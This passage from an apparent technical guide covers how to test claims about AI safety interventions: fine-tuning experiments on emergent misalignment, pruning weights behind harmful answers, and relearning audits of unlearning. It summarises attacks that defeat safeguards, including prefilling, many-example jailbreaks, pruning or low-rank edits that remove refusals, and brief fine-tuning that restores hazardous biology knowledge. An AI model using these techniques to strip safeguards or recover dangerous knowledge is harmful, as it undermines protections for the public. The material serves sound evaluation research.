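The fine-tuning data must also be able to produce the behavior being tested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that fine-tuning on insecure code consistently caused misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, while reckless medical advice caused it in all 12 models they tested. If a small model shows no misalignment after training on insecure code, that is therefore weak evidence that its persona features are harmless. The format of the data matters too. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on web documents that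 strongly activated the persona features did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on the same content did once a language model had rewritten it as questions and answers.

A good test includes fine-tuning on both examples of the unwanted behavior and unrelated data. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B to follow planted hints toward wrong answers, then trained it not to. It still followed them on 5.9 percent of the questions that it otherwise got right. The rate rose to 11.1 percent after fine-tuning on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, and to 35.5 percent after 2,000 examples of following hints. Unrelated examples had little effect on a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code.

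A control run should use good answers to the same kind of question, similar in length to the bad answers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure misalignment almost at once, and the models then seemed immune to further misalignment. According to Nadaf, the good answers differed in length from the bad ones, and the apparent immunity disappeared when the lengths were matched.

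A low learning rate can hide an effect. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code at 3 percent of the default rate, the model kept 97.7 percent of its performance on the narrow task but showed 76.5 percent less misalignment. A tester should try the rate a real user would choose, along with higher and lower ones, and check each time that the model learned the task. In one of Drake and Eberstadt's runs, a rank-1 LoRA learned nothing because the rate was too low, so the absence of misalignment was uninformative. High rates can cause general damage to a model, which should be visible in the control run.

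Training should continue well after the model has learned the task. In the seven runs where training on insecure code caused misalignment in Schreiber and Goldstein's open models, the models had learned an average of 93 percent of the task at the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. With training on medical advice, misalignment appeared much earlier, after the models had learned about 39 percent of the task. Testing saved checkpoints shows when an effect begins, and a single early checkpoint can mislead. A study by He and colleagues compared two ways of stopping Qwen3-4B from following hints. After training on 500 examples of following hints, both versions followed them about 7.5 percent of the time, but after 2,000 examples, one version followed them less often than the other.

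Finally, the tester should repeat the training with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. Drake and Eberstadt used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code in five runs, and the model became misaligned in four of them. In the fifth, the misalignment rate was 0.12 percent, the same as after training on secure code.

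## Judging a claim that pruning has made a model safer

Some researchers try to make a model safer by deleting the components behind a harmful behavior. To conclude from a drop in harmful answers that they have succeeded, they need four premises:

1. The deleted components supported the harmful behavior.
2. Nothing left in the model can take over from them.
3. The tests cover the inputs that the model will meet, including attacks and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.
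4. Nobody will retrain the model.

### Removing a skill neuron by neuron

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove whole skills from language models, such as writing code. They scored each neuron by comparing its importance on text that shows the skill (the forget set) with its importance on other text (the retain set):

score = importance on forget set / (importance on retain set + ε)

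Importance here usually means the neuron's average absolute activation, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They deleted the 2 percent of neurons with the highest scores, recalculated the scores, and repeated. Recalculating accounts for backup neurons that become active after a deletion.

In OPT-6.7B, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, pruning that reduced accuracy on code by about 35 percent also reduced accuracy on general text by 5 percent. When accuracy on code fell by about 80 percent, accuracy on general text fell by 20 percent. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text, presumably because similar skills share more neurons.

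Pruning 0.5 percent of the neurons in both the neuron blocks and the attention layers of Llama-2-7B cut the share of its generated comments that were toxic from 1.5 percent to zero, while its MMLU score fell only from 33.6 to 33.0 percent. But by the rule of three, zero toxic comments in a sample of 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3 percent.

Pochinkov and Schoots suspected that pruning was more likely than other methods to remove a behavior rather than hide it. Because of the cost, they did not retrain the pruned models to test this. There is reason to doubt it, because Lo and colleagues' models quickly relearned place names after losing half their neurons.

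### Pruning the weights behind harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, deleted far less and tested the result far more thoroughly. They worked mainly with three chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. They deleted about 0.0005 percent of the weights, or roughly 40,000 in the Llama model. They present the deletion as a way to study how models produce harmful text, not as a finished safety measure.

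They chose the weights as follows:

1. Take 412 harmful requests, with answers from a copy of the model that no longer refuses.
2. For each weight W, calculate the score I(W), the average of W × ∂L/∂W. Here L is the negative log-probability of the harmful answer.
3. Calculate a similar score on 412 ordinary instructions, ignoring its sign.
4. List the weights that do most to support the harmful answers, remove from the list any that rank highly on ordinary instructions, and delete the rest.

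The sign in the second step matters. Deleting a weight changes it by −W, so the loss changes by about −W × ∂L/∂W, which is −I(W). Suppose two weights both equal 0.5 and have gradients of −0.004 and +0.004, so their scores are −0.002 and +0.002. Deleting the first makes the harmful answer less likely, and deleting the second makes it more likely. Many pruning methods ignore the sign and would rank the two weights equally. Orgad and colleagues ignored the sign for ordinary instructions because they wanted to protect every influential weight.

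The researchers calculated the score for each weight separately and assumed that the loss changes linearly, so they still had to test the effect of deleting all the weights together.

### Did the deleted weights support harmful answers?

The researchers measured harmfulness with an automatic classifier that scores a refusal or a useless answer 0 and a specific, useful answer 1. As a control, they deleted random weights that matched the chosen ones in number and size within each weight matrix. This did not noticeably change harmfulness or ordinary performance, so the effect depends on which weights they deleted.

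A model can become less harmful because it refuses more often, even if it could still write the harmful answer. The researchers attacked the models by prefilling, or writing the first few words of a compliant answer and letting the model continue. Even under this attack, pruning raised the share of Llama's answers with a refusal or warning from 35 to 60 percent, so they repeated the attack on models whose refusals they had also disabled. The table shows the largest reduction in harmfulness they could achieve while losing at most 10 percentage points on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge.

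| Model | Reduction under prefilling | Reduction with refusal also disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.9% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96.3% | 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 90.4% | 39.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B, trained on example answers | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after preference optimization | 98.0% | 94.1% |

In the Llama and Qwen models and the later version of OLMo, the reduction in harmful answers persisted even when the models no longer refused, which is good evidence that the deleted weights supported those answers. In Mistral and the earlier version of OLMo, much of the apparent reduction came from more frequent refusals. A developer who had tested those two models only with prefilling would have wrongly reported that pruning removed their ability to produce harmful answers, when that ability was still mostly intact.

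The same procedure failed to isolate factual knowledge. When Orgad and colleagues deleted weights chosen using trivia questions, harmfulness fell roughly in proportion to factual accuracy. This control shows that the method doesn't isolate every capability. It may also fail for developers who want to delete dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more infectious, because such knowledge may be more like trivia than like a general tendency to write harmful text.

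### Could the rest of the model take over?

Running the pruned model already tests for backup components that take over immediately on the tested inputs. But two further experiments suggest that much of the support for harmful answers is redundant.

In one experiment, the researchers deleted only the chosen weights in the first half of the layers, or only those in the second half. With prefilling and refusal disabled, the 14B Qwen model scored 0.13 for harmfulness after the whole set was deleted, 0.70 after only the first half was, and 0.63 after only the second half was. Either remaining half was therefore enough to keep the model harmful.

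The other experiment kept the top-ranked weights and deleted the next-ranked ones. This also reduced harmfulness, though by less, and it damaged instruction following more in Llama. So the weights just below the cutoff support harmful answers too, and pruning only the top-ranked weights leaves them in the model.

Refusal is an even clearer example of a behavior that may have no single set of weights behind it. Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal in Llama by deleting either of two sets of weights that barely overlapped, one about 2,600 times as large as the other.

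### Attacks and harmless requests

A developer can't collect examples of every kind of harm, but pruning on some types can protect against others. In one experiment, researchers chose which weights to prune using one type of harmful request, such as malware, and tested the pruned model on another, such as hate speech, after removing any request that belonged to both. Harmfulness fell substantially for every pair they tested.

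Pruning did not protect equally against all attacks. The table gives average harmfulness scores before and after pruning. The many-example attack fills the prompt with invented conversations in which the model complies with harmful requests.

| Attack | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation plus a role-play instruction | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| Request in an encoded form | – | 0.139 → 0.016 | 0.112 → 0.027 |
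| 4 invented examples | 0.133 → 0.004 | 0.144 → 0.016 | 0.143 → 0.039 |
| 16 invented examples | 0.218 → 0.245 | 0.171 → 0.018 | 0.150 → 0.037 |
| 256 invented examples | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |

Pruning seemed to make Llama almost immune to this attack with 4 examples but gave no protection with 16, so a tester who stopped at 4 would have missed the failure.

The measured reduction also depends on which requests are used for testing. The 97 percent reduction for Llama is the best result from many settings, measured on requests from the same collection as the pruning data. On 150 requests from a separate collection, prefilling with refusal disabled scored 0.67 on the intact model and 0.35 on the pruned one, a reduction of about half.

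Pruning also changed how the models responded to harmless requests. The researchers wrote ordinary questions about financial advice, a subject on which models learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading. Llama refused 70.1 percent of the ordinary questions after pruning, up from 2.3 percent. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, but the 14B version now apologized first in 73 percent of cases.

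Scores on the standard tests fell much less. Llama's score fell from 68 to 64 percent on TriviaQA, and from an average of 63 to 58 percent on a set of multiple-choice tests. These tests contain few questions that sound harmful, so they could not have revealed the new refusals.

Orgad and colleagues report that pruned models can still recognize harmful requests and explain what is wrong with them. But the pruned Llama model also labeled 32 percent of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2 percent, and the models usually refused to explain why a request was harmful unless the researchers supplied the start of the answer. Anyone using a pruned model to moderate content would have to deal with both problems.

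### What retraining brings back

By the classifier's measure, fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples restored much of the pruned models' harmfulness. A second judge, a language model that rated how useful each answer would be to a malicious user, showed a larger difference between the pruned and intact models. After the same fine-tuning, the intact models received a median rating of 9 out of 10, and the pruned models tended to score lower. Some of the pruned models' answers were laid out like harmful answers but had no usable content. When asked for a poem in praise of genocide, the pruned Llama model condemned genocide, but the classifier still scored its answer as more harmful than the intact model's poem (0.47 against 0.36).

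The recovery was therefore partial, but the attack was small, and the experiment doesn't show what thousands of examples would do. Orgad and colleagues conclude that pruning leaves the underlying knowledge in the model.

Harmless fine-tuning can weaken the protection too. The researchers trained intact and pruned models on Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions, and then gave them harmful requests with no further attack.

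| Model | Intact, before → after fine-tuning | Pruned, before → after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.026 → 0.300 | 0.004 → 0.036 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.088 → 0.204 | 0.011 → 0.083 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.095 → 0.224 | 0.013 → 0.153 |

After fine-tuning, the pruned models were still less harmful than the intact ones. But the pruned 32B model's score rose by 0.140, slightly more than the intact model's 0.129, and ended up higher than the intact model's score before fine-tuning. A company that downloads a pruned model and adapts it to its own work could unintentionally lose most of the benefit of pruning.

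Pruning was more successful at preventing emergent misalignment. For each of three kinds of bad advice (medical, financial and extreme sports), the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on 5,000 examples. They used this copy's answers to 1,000 other prompts to choose weights, deleted those weights from the original model, and then fine-tuned the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples. They counted an answer as emergent misalignment only if it was misaligned, coherent and about something other than the fine-tuning topic.

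Pruning these weights substantially reduced such answers, but pruning random weights did not. Targeted pruning usually also worked when the weights had been identified using a different kind of bad advice. The pruned models still learned to give the narrow bad advice as well as the intact ones did, so pruning had not simply stopped them from learning. The researchers link these weights to the persona features that OpenAI found in GPT-4o's activations.

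In one control, deleting the weights that support answers to harmful requests reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less. This is evidence against a single mechanism for all harmful behavior, so a developer can't treat success against one of these problems as evidence about the other. The experiment also used a fixed amount of training, and in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's work misalignment gradually returned when training continued.

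### When pruning removes the safeguards

Pruning can also make a model less safe without much effect on its ordinary test scores. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) identified a set of less than 3 percent of the weights in the 7B Llama 2 chat model. Removing these weights raised the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse from zero to over 90 percent. Its average accuracy on six standard tests fell from 58 percent but stayed above 50 percent.

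Random guessing would score about 37.5 percent on those tests, so a fall from 58 to 50 percent removes about two fifths of the margin over guessing. The measure of harm can also overstate the attack's success, since it counts any answer without standard refusal phrases as a success, even if the answer is nonsense.

Another result avoids the first problem. When Wei and colleagues removed a few directions from the weight matrices instead of individual weights, average accuracy on the six standard tests was still 58 percent, so the directions looked inert on those tests. But the model failed to refuse 71 percent of plain harmful requests, and over 90 percent when the researchers also used either of two attacks.

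A safety test can also miss the damage. After Wei and colleagues removed less than 1 percent of the weights, the model still refused most plain harmful requests, but attacks succeeded almost every time. An engineer who prunes a chat model to save memory should therefore test its refusals under attack and compare the results with the original model's. Ordinary performance is a poor guide to safety, as the trust tests of compressed models also showed.

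Freezing the weights that mattered most for safety did little to preserve refusals during fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues froze up to 67 percent of the model's weights, starting with those most important for refusal, and fine-tuned the rest on 100 ordinary instructions. The model then failed to refuse 89 percent of harmful requests, compared with 94 percent when nothing was frozen. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safeguards.

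### Spreading refusal over more of the network

If refusal depends on a few neurons, a developer could try to make it depend on more. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, do this by switching off the neurons most important for refusal while training the model to refuse. They switch off more of these neurons in stages, so that training makes refusal depend on others, and restore all the switched-off neurons at the end.

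They then attacked the models by searching for refusal neurons again and pruning those. The first three columns of figures give average harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, using the most harmful answer to each request across all rounds of pruning. The last column gives the average success rate of ten ways of disguising a harmful request.

| Model | Original, after pruning attack | Retrained, after the same attack | Retrained, after three times as many pruning rounds | Success of disguised requests |
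|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 42% → 13% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 48% → 18% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 53% → 33% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 69% → 27% |

Some of the improvement comes from the extra safety training. In Gemma, the same training with no neurons switched off reduced the score from 0.71 to 0.52, and switching off random neurons gave 0.50. The full method scored 0.23, well below both, so the choice of neurons matters.

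The side effects look small. Scores on four of five general tests changed by less than 4 percentage points, and the score on the fifth, which measures truthfulness, improved by 9 to 14 points. The models refused at most 4 of 100 harmless prompts containing words such as "kill". However, the training data included 150 other prompts from the same collection, so the models could refuse other harmless requests more often.

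In Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's experiments, about 2,000 training examples were enough for other parts of the models to support refusal while the neurons that usually support it were off. Training could probably rebuild a deleted ability to give harmful answers in the same way, but they did not test attacks that fine-tune the model or directly measure how widely refusal had spread.

### A worked verdict

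Suppose a company releases an 8-billion-parameter chat model with downloadable weights and announces: "Pruning has permanently removed this model's ability to write malware, at no cost to users." It gives the following evidence:

- The company deleted 40,000 weights, which it chose using malware requests.
- It tested 300 new malware requests with prefilled answers. The intact model gave 180 useful answers and the pruned model gave none.
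- Deleting 40,000 random weights of similar size left 176 useful answers.
- The model's MMLU score fell from 68.2 to 67.9 percent.

| Premise | What the evidence covers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The deleted weights supported malware writing | The choice of weights mattered under this attack | A test with refusal disabled, because the model may only be refusing more |
| Nothing left can take over | Nothing took over on these 300 requests | Other prompts, and training that could strengthen the remaining weights |
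| The tests cover the inputs it will meet | Requests like these, with one attack | Other attacks, and harmless questions about computer security |
| Nobody will retrain it | Nothing | The premise is unrealistic, because anyone can download the weights |

The words "permanently", "ability" and "at no cost" all have to go. By the rule of three, the true rate of useful answers to requests like these could still be as high as 1 percent. The strongest wording that the evidence allows is:

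"With its weights as released, the pruned model gave useful answers to none of 300 new malware requests under a prefilling attack, compared with 180 before pruning. Its true rate of useful answers to such requests is probably below 1 percent. Random pruning had almost no effect. MMLU fell by 0.3 points. We have not tested the model with refusal disabled, under other attacks, on harmless security questions, or after fine-tuning."

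## Auditing unlearning by retraining the model

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it, so a claim that a model has lost dangerous knowledge needs a test that includes fine-tuning. When an unlearned model fails questions about a subject, unlearning may have removed the knowledge from the weights (deletion) or only stopped the model from using it (suppression). The score is the same in both cases, so a relearning test distinguishes them by fine-tuning the unlearned model a little and checking whether the knowledge returns faster than a model could learn it for the first time.

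### How the test works

Fine-tuning can also teach the forgotten facts afresh, which is why Lo and colleagues' results on place names were hard to interpret. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this by training on some of the forgotten facts and testing on others:

1. Collect facts that the original model knows and that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
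2. Divide them at random into a training set T and a test set V. Deeb and Roger put 628 questions in T and 157 in V.
3. Make the model unlearn the facts in both sets.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T, then test it on V.
5. Do the same fine-tuning and testing with the original model, and with a reference model that never learned any of the facts.

If unlearning suppressed the facts, it probably did so through a change that affects many of them at once. Training on T weakens that change, and the answers to V come back too. If unlearning deleted the facts, T is no help with V, and the model should score about the same as the never-taught reference. The share of the knowledge that came back is

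(R − N) / (O − N),

where R, O and N are the scores on V of the unlearned model, the original and the never-taught reference, all after fine-tuning on T.

Suppose the original model scores 65 percent on V, with or without the extra fine-tuning. After unlearning, it scores 28 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing on four-option questions. Fine-tuning on T raises its score to 60 percent, while the never-taught reference scores 30 percent after the same fine-tuning. The fraction of the knowledge that came back is therefore (60 − 30) / (65 − 30) = 30/35, or about 86 percent. An auditor who tested the model only before fine-tuning would have concluded that the unlearning had fully worked.

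The 86 percent figure is imprecise because the test had only 157 questions. At that size, a score of 60 percent has a margin of error of about 8 points, which alone puts the share recovered between 64 and 108 percent. With 1,000 questions, the range narrows to between 77 and 94 percent.

An auditor can easily find a reference model that was never taught a set of invented facts. Such a model rarely exists for facts from pretraining, because nobody has a second copy of a large model trained on everything except those facts. The auditor can instead run the test with invented facts in the same format. Deeb and Roger did this with random names and birth years, and a model that had not been taught them scored at most 31.2 percent after fine-tuning. They took the best result over several learning rates and epochs, so luck may explain the few points above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The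 auditor should run the same search on the reference and unlearned models so that luck raises both scores equally.

A low share recovered doesn't prove that unlearning deleted the facts. If unlearning blocked each fact separately, training on T would unblock only the facts in T. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, because nobody can divide a skill into parts that don't help with one another.

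### The first results

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. Gradient difference trains the model to do worse on the forget set while still doing well on the retain set. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the model's activations toward noise on text about the subject to be forgotten. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. For facts learned in pretraining, fine-tuning on T restored accuracy on V to at least 88 percent of the original model's, as long as unlearning had lowered accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5 percent.

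The 88 percent figure is a ratio that isn't corrected for guessing. With the numbers in the example above, a model that had lost all the knowledge would still reach 30/65, or 46 percent, and a ratio of 88 percent would mean that 78 percent of the knowledge had returned. The 88 percent is therefore somewhat too high, although most of the knowledge clearly did return.

When Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25 percent, fine-tuning still recovered most of the forgotten years. The need to protect other abilities therefore does not seem to have prevented deletion.

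The result was different for the invented birthdays, which the model had learned by fine-tuning. After unlearning by gradient difference or training on wrong answers, retraining recovered less than 35 percent of the model's accuracy, hardly better than the score of a model never taught the birthdays. Facts learned in a brief fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining, so an audit that uses only invented facts could make an unlearning method look better than it is.

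Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, found that retraining on very little data can be enough to recover unlearned knowledge. They used the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Zephyr-7B scored 64.4 percent before unlearning. The table shows the effect of fine-tuning the unlearned models on ten examples of harmless biology. NPO (negative preference optimization) is an unlearning method that lowers the probability of unwanted answers, and DPO (direct preference optimization) here trains the model to refuse.

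| Method | Score after unlearning or refusal training | Score after ten harmless examples | Share recovered, taking guessing as 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 93% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 70% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 57.0% | 81% |

With 1,000 such examples, all three models recovered fully. There was no comparison with a model that had never been taught the material, and 1,000 examples might teach some biology that helps on the test. But ten examples could hardly teach the answers to 1,273 questions about dangerous biology.

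Two other experiments support this reading. Adding a specially chosen string of text before each question raised the RMU model's score to 53.9 percent. Deleting 0.9 percent of its weights, which the researchers had identified as responsible for the forgetting, raised it to 54.0 percent. Neither experiment involved any training, so much of the knowledge must still have been in the model.

### Whether retraining predicts other attacks

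A company that keeps its weights private may care less about fine-tuning than about prompts that bring back unlearned knowledge, but nobody can try every prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, examined whether tampering with a model's weights or activations could substitute for trying the prompts that a tester hasn't thought of. They made 65 unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct using eight methods, and tested each against five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering.

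The table shows the WMDP biology scores for some of the best versions, along with a rating of the model's written answers before any attack. ELM and representation rerouting are also unlearning methods, and TAR trains a model to resist later fine-tuning.

| Method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Writing, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
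| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. They reversed more than 30 points of apparent forgetting for every method that left the model usable. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points.

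In 64 of the 65 models, the better of two types of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a prompt attack that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it in 60 models. Fine-tuning therefore gives a reasonable pessimistic estimate of what an unknown prompt could achieve, but not a guaranteed upper limit. It is a poor estimate of how well prompt attacks actually do. With representation rerouting, for example, the best prompt attack reached 28 percent, while tampering reached 66 percent.

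Results from milder tampering correlated more closely with results from the prompt attacks. Models that recovered more after pruning, or after fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, also tended to be more vulnerable to prompts, including the Institute's, although that correlation was weaker. When Che and colleagues predicted each model's worst result under prompt attacks from four other attacks, allowing tampering attacks among the four modestly raised the correlation between prediction and outcome, from 0.77 to 0.83. Most of the 65 models are snapshots from eight training runs on one base model, so they amount to far fewer than 65 independent tests.

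### Whether unrelated data is enough

Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning on unrelated data can bring knowledge back. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) found that it recovered very little in some cases. They used WAGLE, which restricts unlearning to the most influential weights, to make the model Yi-6B forget scientific abstracts and code over 50 successive removal requests. Before unlearning, the model's accuracy on this text was 78.9 percent.

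| Study | Fine-tuning data | Amount | Learning rate | Accuracy on forgotten material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeb and Roger | Other forgotten facts | 628 questions, up to 6 epochs | Best of six, from 10⁻⁷ to 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | At least 88% of the original's |
| Łucki and colleagues, RMU | Harmless text from the same field | 10 examples, 3 epochs | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 29.9% → 61.6% |
| Xu and colleagues, WAGLE | Text from the retain set | Half of the retain set | 2 × 10⁻⁵ in unlearning | 37.8% → 46.9% |
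| Xu and colleagues, WAGLE | Text on other subjects | Same amount as the forgotten text | 4 × 10⁻⁵ in unlearning | 27.8% → 31.5% |

Much of the disagreement is about the word "unrelated". Łucki and colleagues used it for harmless biology when the forgotten subject was dangerous biology, while Xu and colleagues used it for text from other domains. Data closer to the forgotten subject probably works better because it activates more of the components that the unlearning changed. In experiments by Che and colleagues, too, fine-tuning on Wikipedia behaved more like the weaker prompt attacks than like fine-tuning on biology papers.

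Unlearning in the WAGLE experiments also removed much more of the knowledge the model was supposed to keep. RMU had lowered Zephyr's general MMLU score only from 58.1 to 57.1 percent. In the last row of the table, WAGLE lowered accuracy on the retain set from 65.5 to 51.4 percent.

The learning rates don't clearly explain why retraining reversed the unlearning in some studies and not in others. The rate in the second row is roughly 60 to 2,000 times as high as those in the first, but Deeb and Roger used an optimizer that needs lower rates than usual, and Łucki and colleagues trained a LoRA, which usually needs higher ones. The rates listed for Xu and colleagues are for the unlearning, not the attempt to reverse it. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference either, since retraining succeeded with ten examples but failed with far more text.

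The WAGLE result is weak evidence of deletion. In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues restored performance with as little as 10 percent of the forget set. They found forgetting that they call "seemingly irreversible" only after they both changed the unlearning method and limited the attacker to retain-set or unrelated text. An auditor should retrain on the closest data that can't teach the answers, which means other forgotten facts where those are available. Recovery from more distant data is strong evidence of suppression, but failure to recover with such data is only weak evidence of deletion.

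### Damaged models that look resistant

A model can fail to relearn forgotten data because the unlearning has ruined it. Xu and colleagues put Yi-6B through 100 successive unlearning requests using gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the forget set. They then fine-tuned it on everything it had forgotten. The original model's accuracy was 78.9 percent on the forget set and 65.5 percent on the retain set.

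| Learning rate in unlearning | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.8%, 14.4% | 80.8%, 65.2% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1%, 6.2% | 80.0%, 65.0% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0%, 0.0% | 2.1%, 1.8% |

The retain-set scores in the last row show that the model could no longer do anything, which someone who saw only the forget-set scores might mistake for permanent removal of the knowledge. The models in the first two rows looked almost as badly damaged but recovered completely, so apparent damage alone doesn't show that a model can't recover.

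Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, look for this kind of damage inside the model. For each weight, TRIAGE measures how sensitive the loss on a body of text C is to that weight, by averaging the squared gradient over the text. It then compares all these sensitivities, F(C), before and after unlearning:

change on C = ‖F_before(C) − F_after(C)‖ / ‖F_before(C)‖.

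The calculation uses text on the forgotten subject, harmless text from the same field, and general text from Wikipedia. If every change is below 1.5 percent, TRIAGE classifies the unlearning as having done nothing. If the change on general text is more than 1 percent, and at least three quarters of the larger change on the other two, it classifies the unlearning as globally destructive. It classifies the remaining cases by whether the change was larger on the forgotten subject than on the harmless text from the same field.

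Ataee and Triantafillou ran a relearning test on 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, in addition to TRIAGE, which is not a relearning test. They fine-tuned each version on 50 documents from the forget set, at a single learning rate, and measured how many points of WMDP accuracy it regained.

| Effect of unlearning | Change on general text | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|
| Did nothing (3 models) | Under 1% | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
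| Changed mainly the subject or its field (5 models) | 0.2% to 2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Globally destructive (3 models) | 11.4% to 15.3% | 0 to 1.2 points |

The models in the first and last rows regained almost nothing, three because they had never forgotten the material and three because they could no longer use it or much else. The number of points regained therefore means little without the scores before and after unlearning.

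An auditor may not need TRIAGE to find the ruined models, because their accuracy on general questions had also collapsed. An ordinary benchmark can detect that with less computation than TRIAGE, which took two to three hours per model on three large graphics processors. TRIAGE may be more useful for detecting hidden side effects. DPO lowered accuracy on neighboring subjects by only 6.6 percent but changed the sensitivities there by 17.8 percent, more than twice the change for the forgotten subject. Ataee and Triantafillou don't establish whether such a change does harm later.

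Incoherent output alone doesn't make a model resistant to tampering. Gradient difference and TAR left Che and colleagues' models about equally incoherent, but tampering raised the gradient difference model's score to 67 percent and the TAR model's to only 36 percent. To check whether a damaged model can still learn, an auditor can try teaching it invented facts with the same amount of training. If it can't learn those, its failure to recover the old facts isn't evidence that unlearning removed them.

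### Attempts that are too weak, and attempts that teach

If an audit makes only a weak attempt to recover the knowledge, it can pass a model that still has it. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this error can be. It tests whether models keep refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning, not whether knowledge survives, but the same problem arises. The researchers tuned the settings of a defense called Booster against a LoRA attack with at most 64 training steps and 2 percent harmful data. Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score was then only 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1 under that attack, but at least 0.82 under a full-strength attack.

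Developers' own tests are often too weak. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers have confirmed at most several hundred. Deeb and Roger found a similar problem with RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning harder. After a wider search over learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

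The opposite error is to teach the model the answers during retraining and then count them as knowledge it had retained. Deeb and Roger made this kind of mistake in an early version of their work. Some names in the birthday data appeared more than once with different birthdays, so the training and test facts were not fully independent, and all the unlearning methods seemed to have failed. After a reviewer asked about duplicates and the researchers removed them, most of the knowledge no longer came back for two of the three methods.

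Fine-tuning on the whole forget set makes this error almost certain. After such training, some of Xu and colleagues' models scored up to 83.8 percent on the forgotten text, compared with 78.9 percent before any unlearning. The researchers suggest that unlearning followed by relearning may improve a model's representations. A simpler explanation is that the models had just been trained on the test material again. Without giving the same fine-tuning to a model that had never been trained on that text, nobody can tell how much of the score came from memory.

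Removing overlap can take a lot of work. To make WMDP suitable for their test, Deeb and Roger excluded questions that tested a skill or resembled another question, keeping 785 of the 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity.

### Setting the budget

An auditor should retrain the model as extensively as a determined user could. For a model with downloadable weights, 16 steps are far too few to support a claim of deletion, though they are enough to refute one. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model, and an auditor should do something similar with both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

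The search also needs a limit on damage, because fine-tuning can ruin a model. Hossain and colleagues counted only attacks that lowered general ability by at most 10 percent. Without that limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B under full fine-tuning scored 18 percent on a general knowledge test, down from 59. In a test of unlearning, such damage could hide knowledge that a less damaging attack would have recovered.

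The auditor can use the never-taught reference to tell when the training budget is too large. Its score on V should stay near the guessing level however long it trains on T. If the score starts to climb, the training is teaching something that helps with V, and the auditor should reduce the budget or remove the overlap between T and V.

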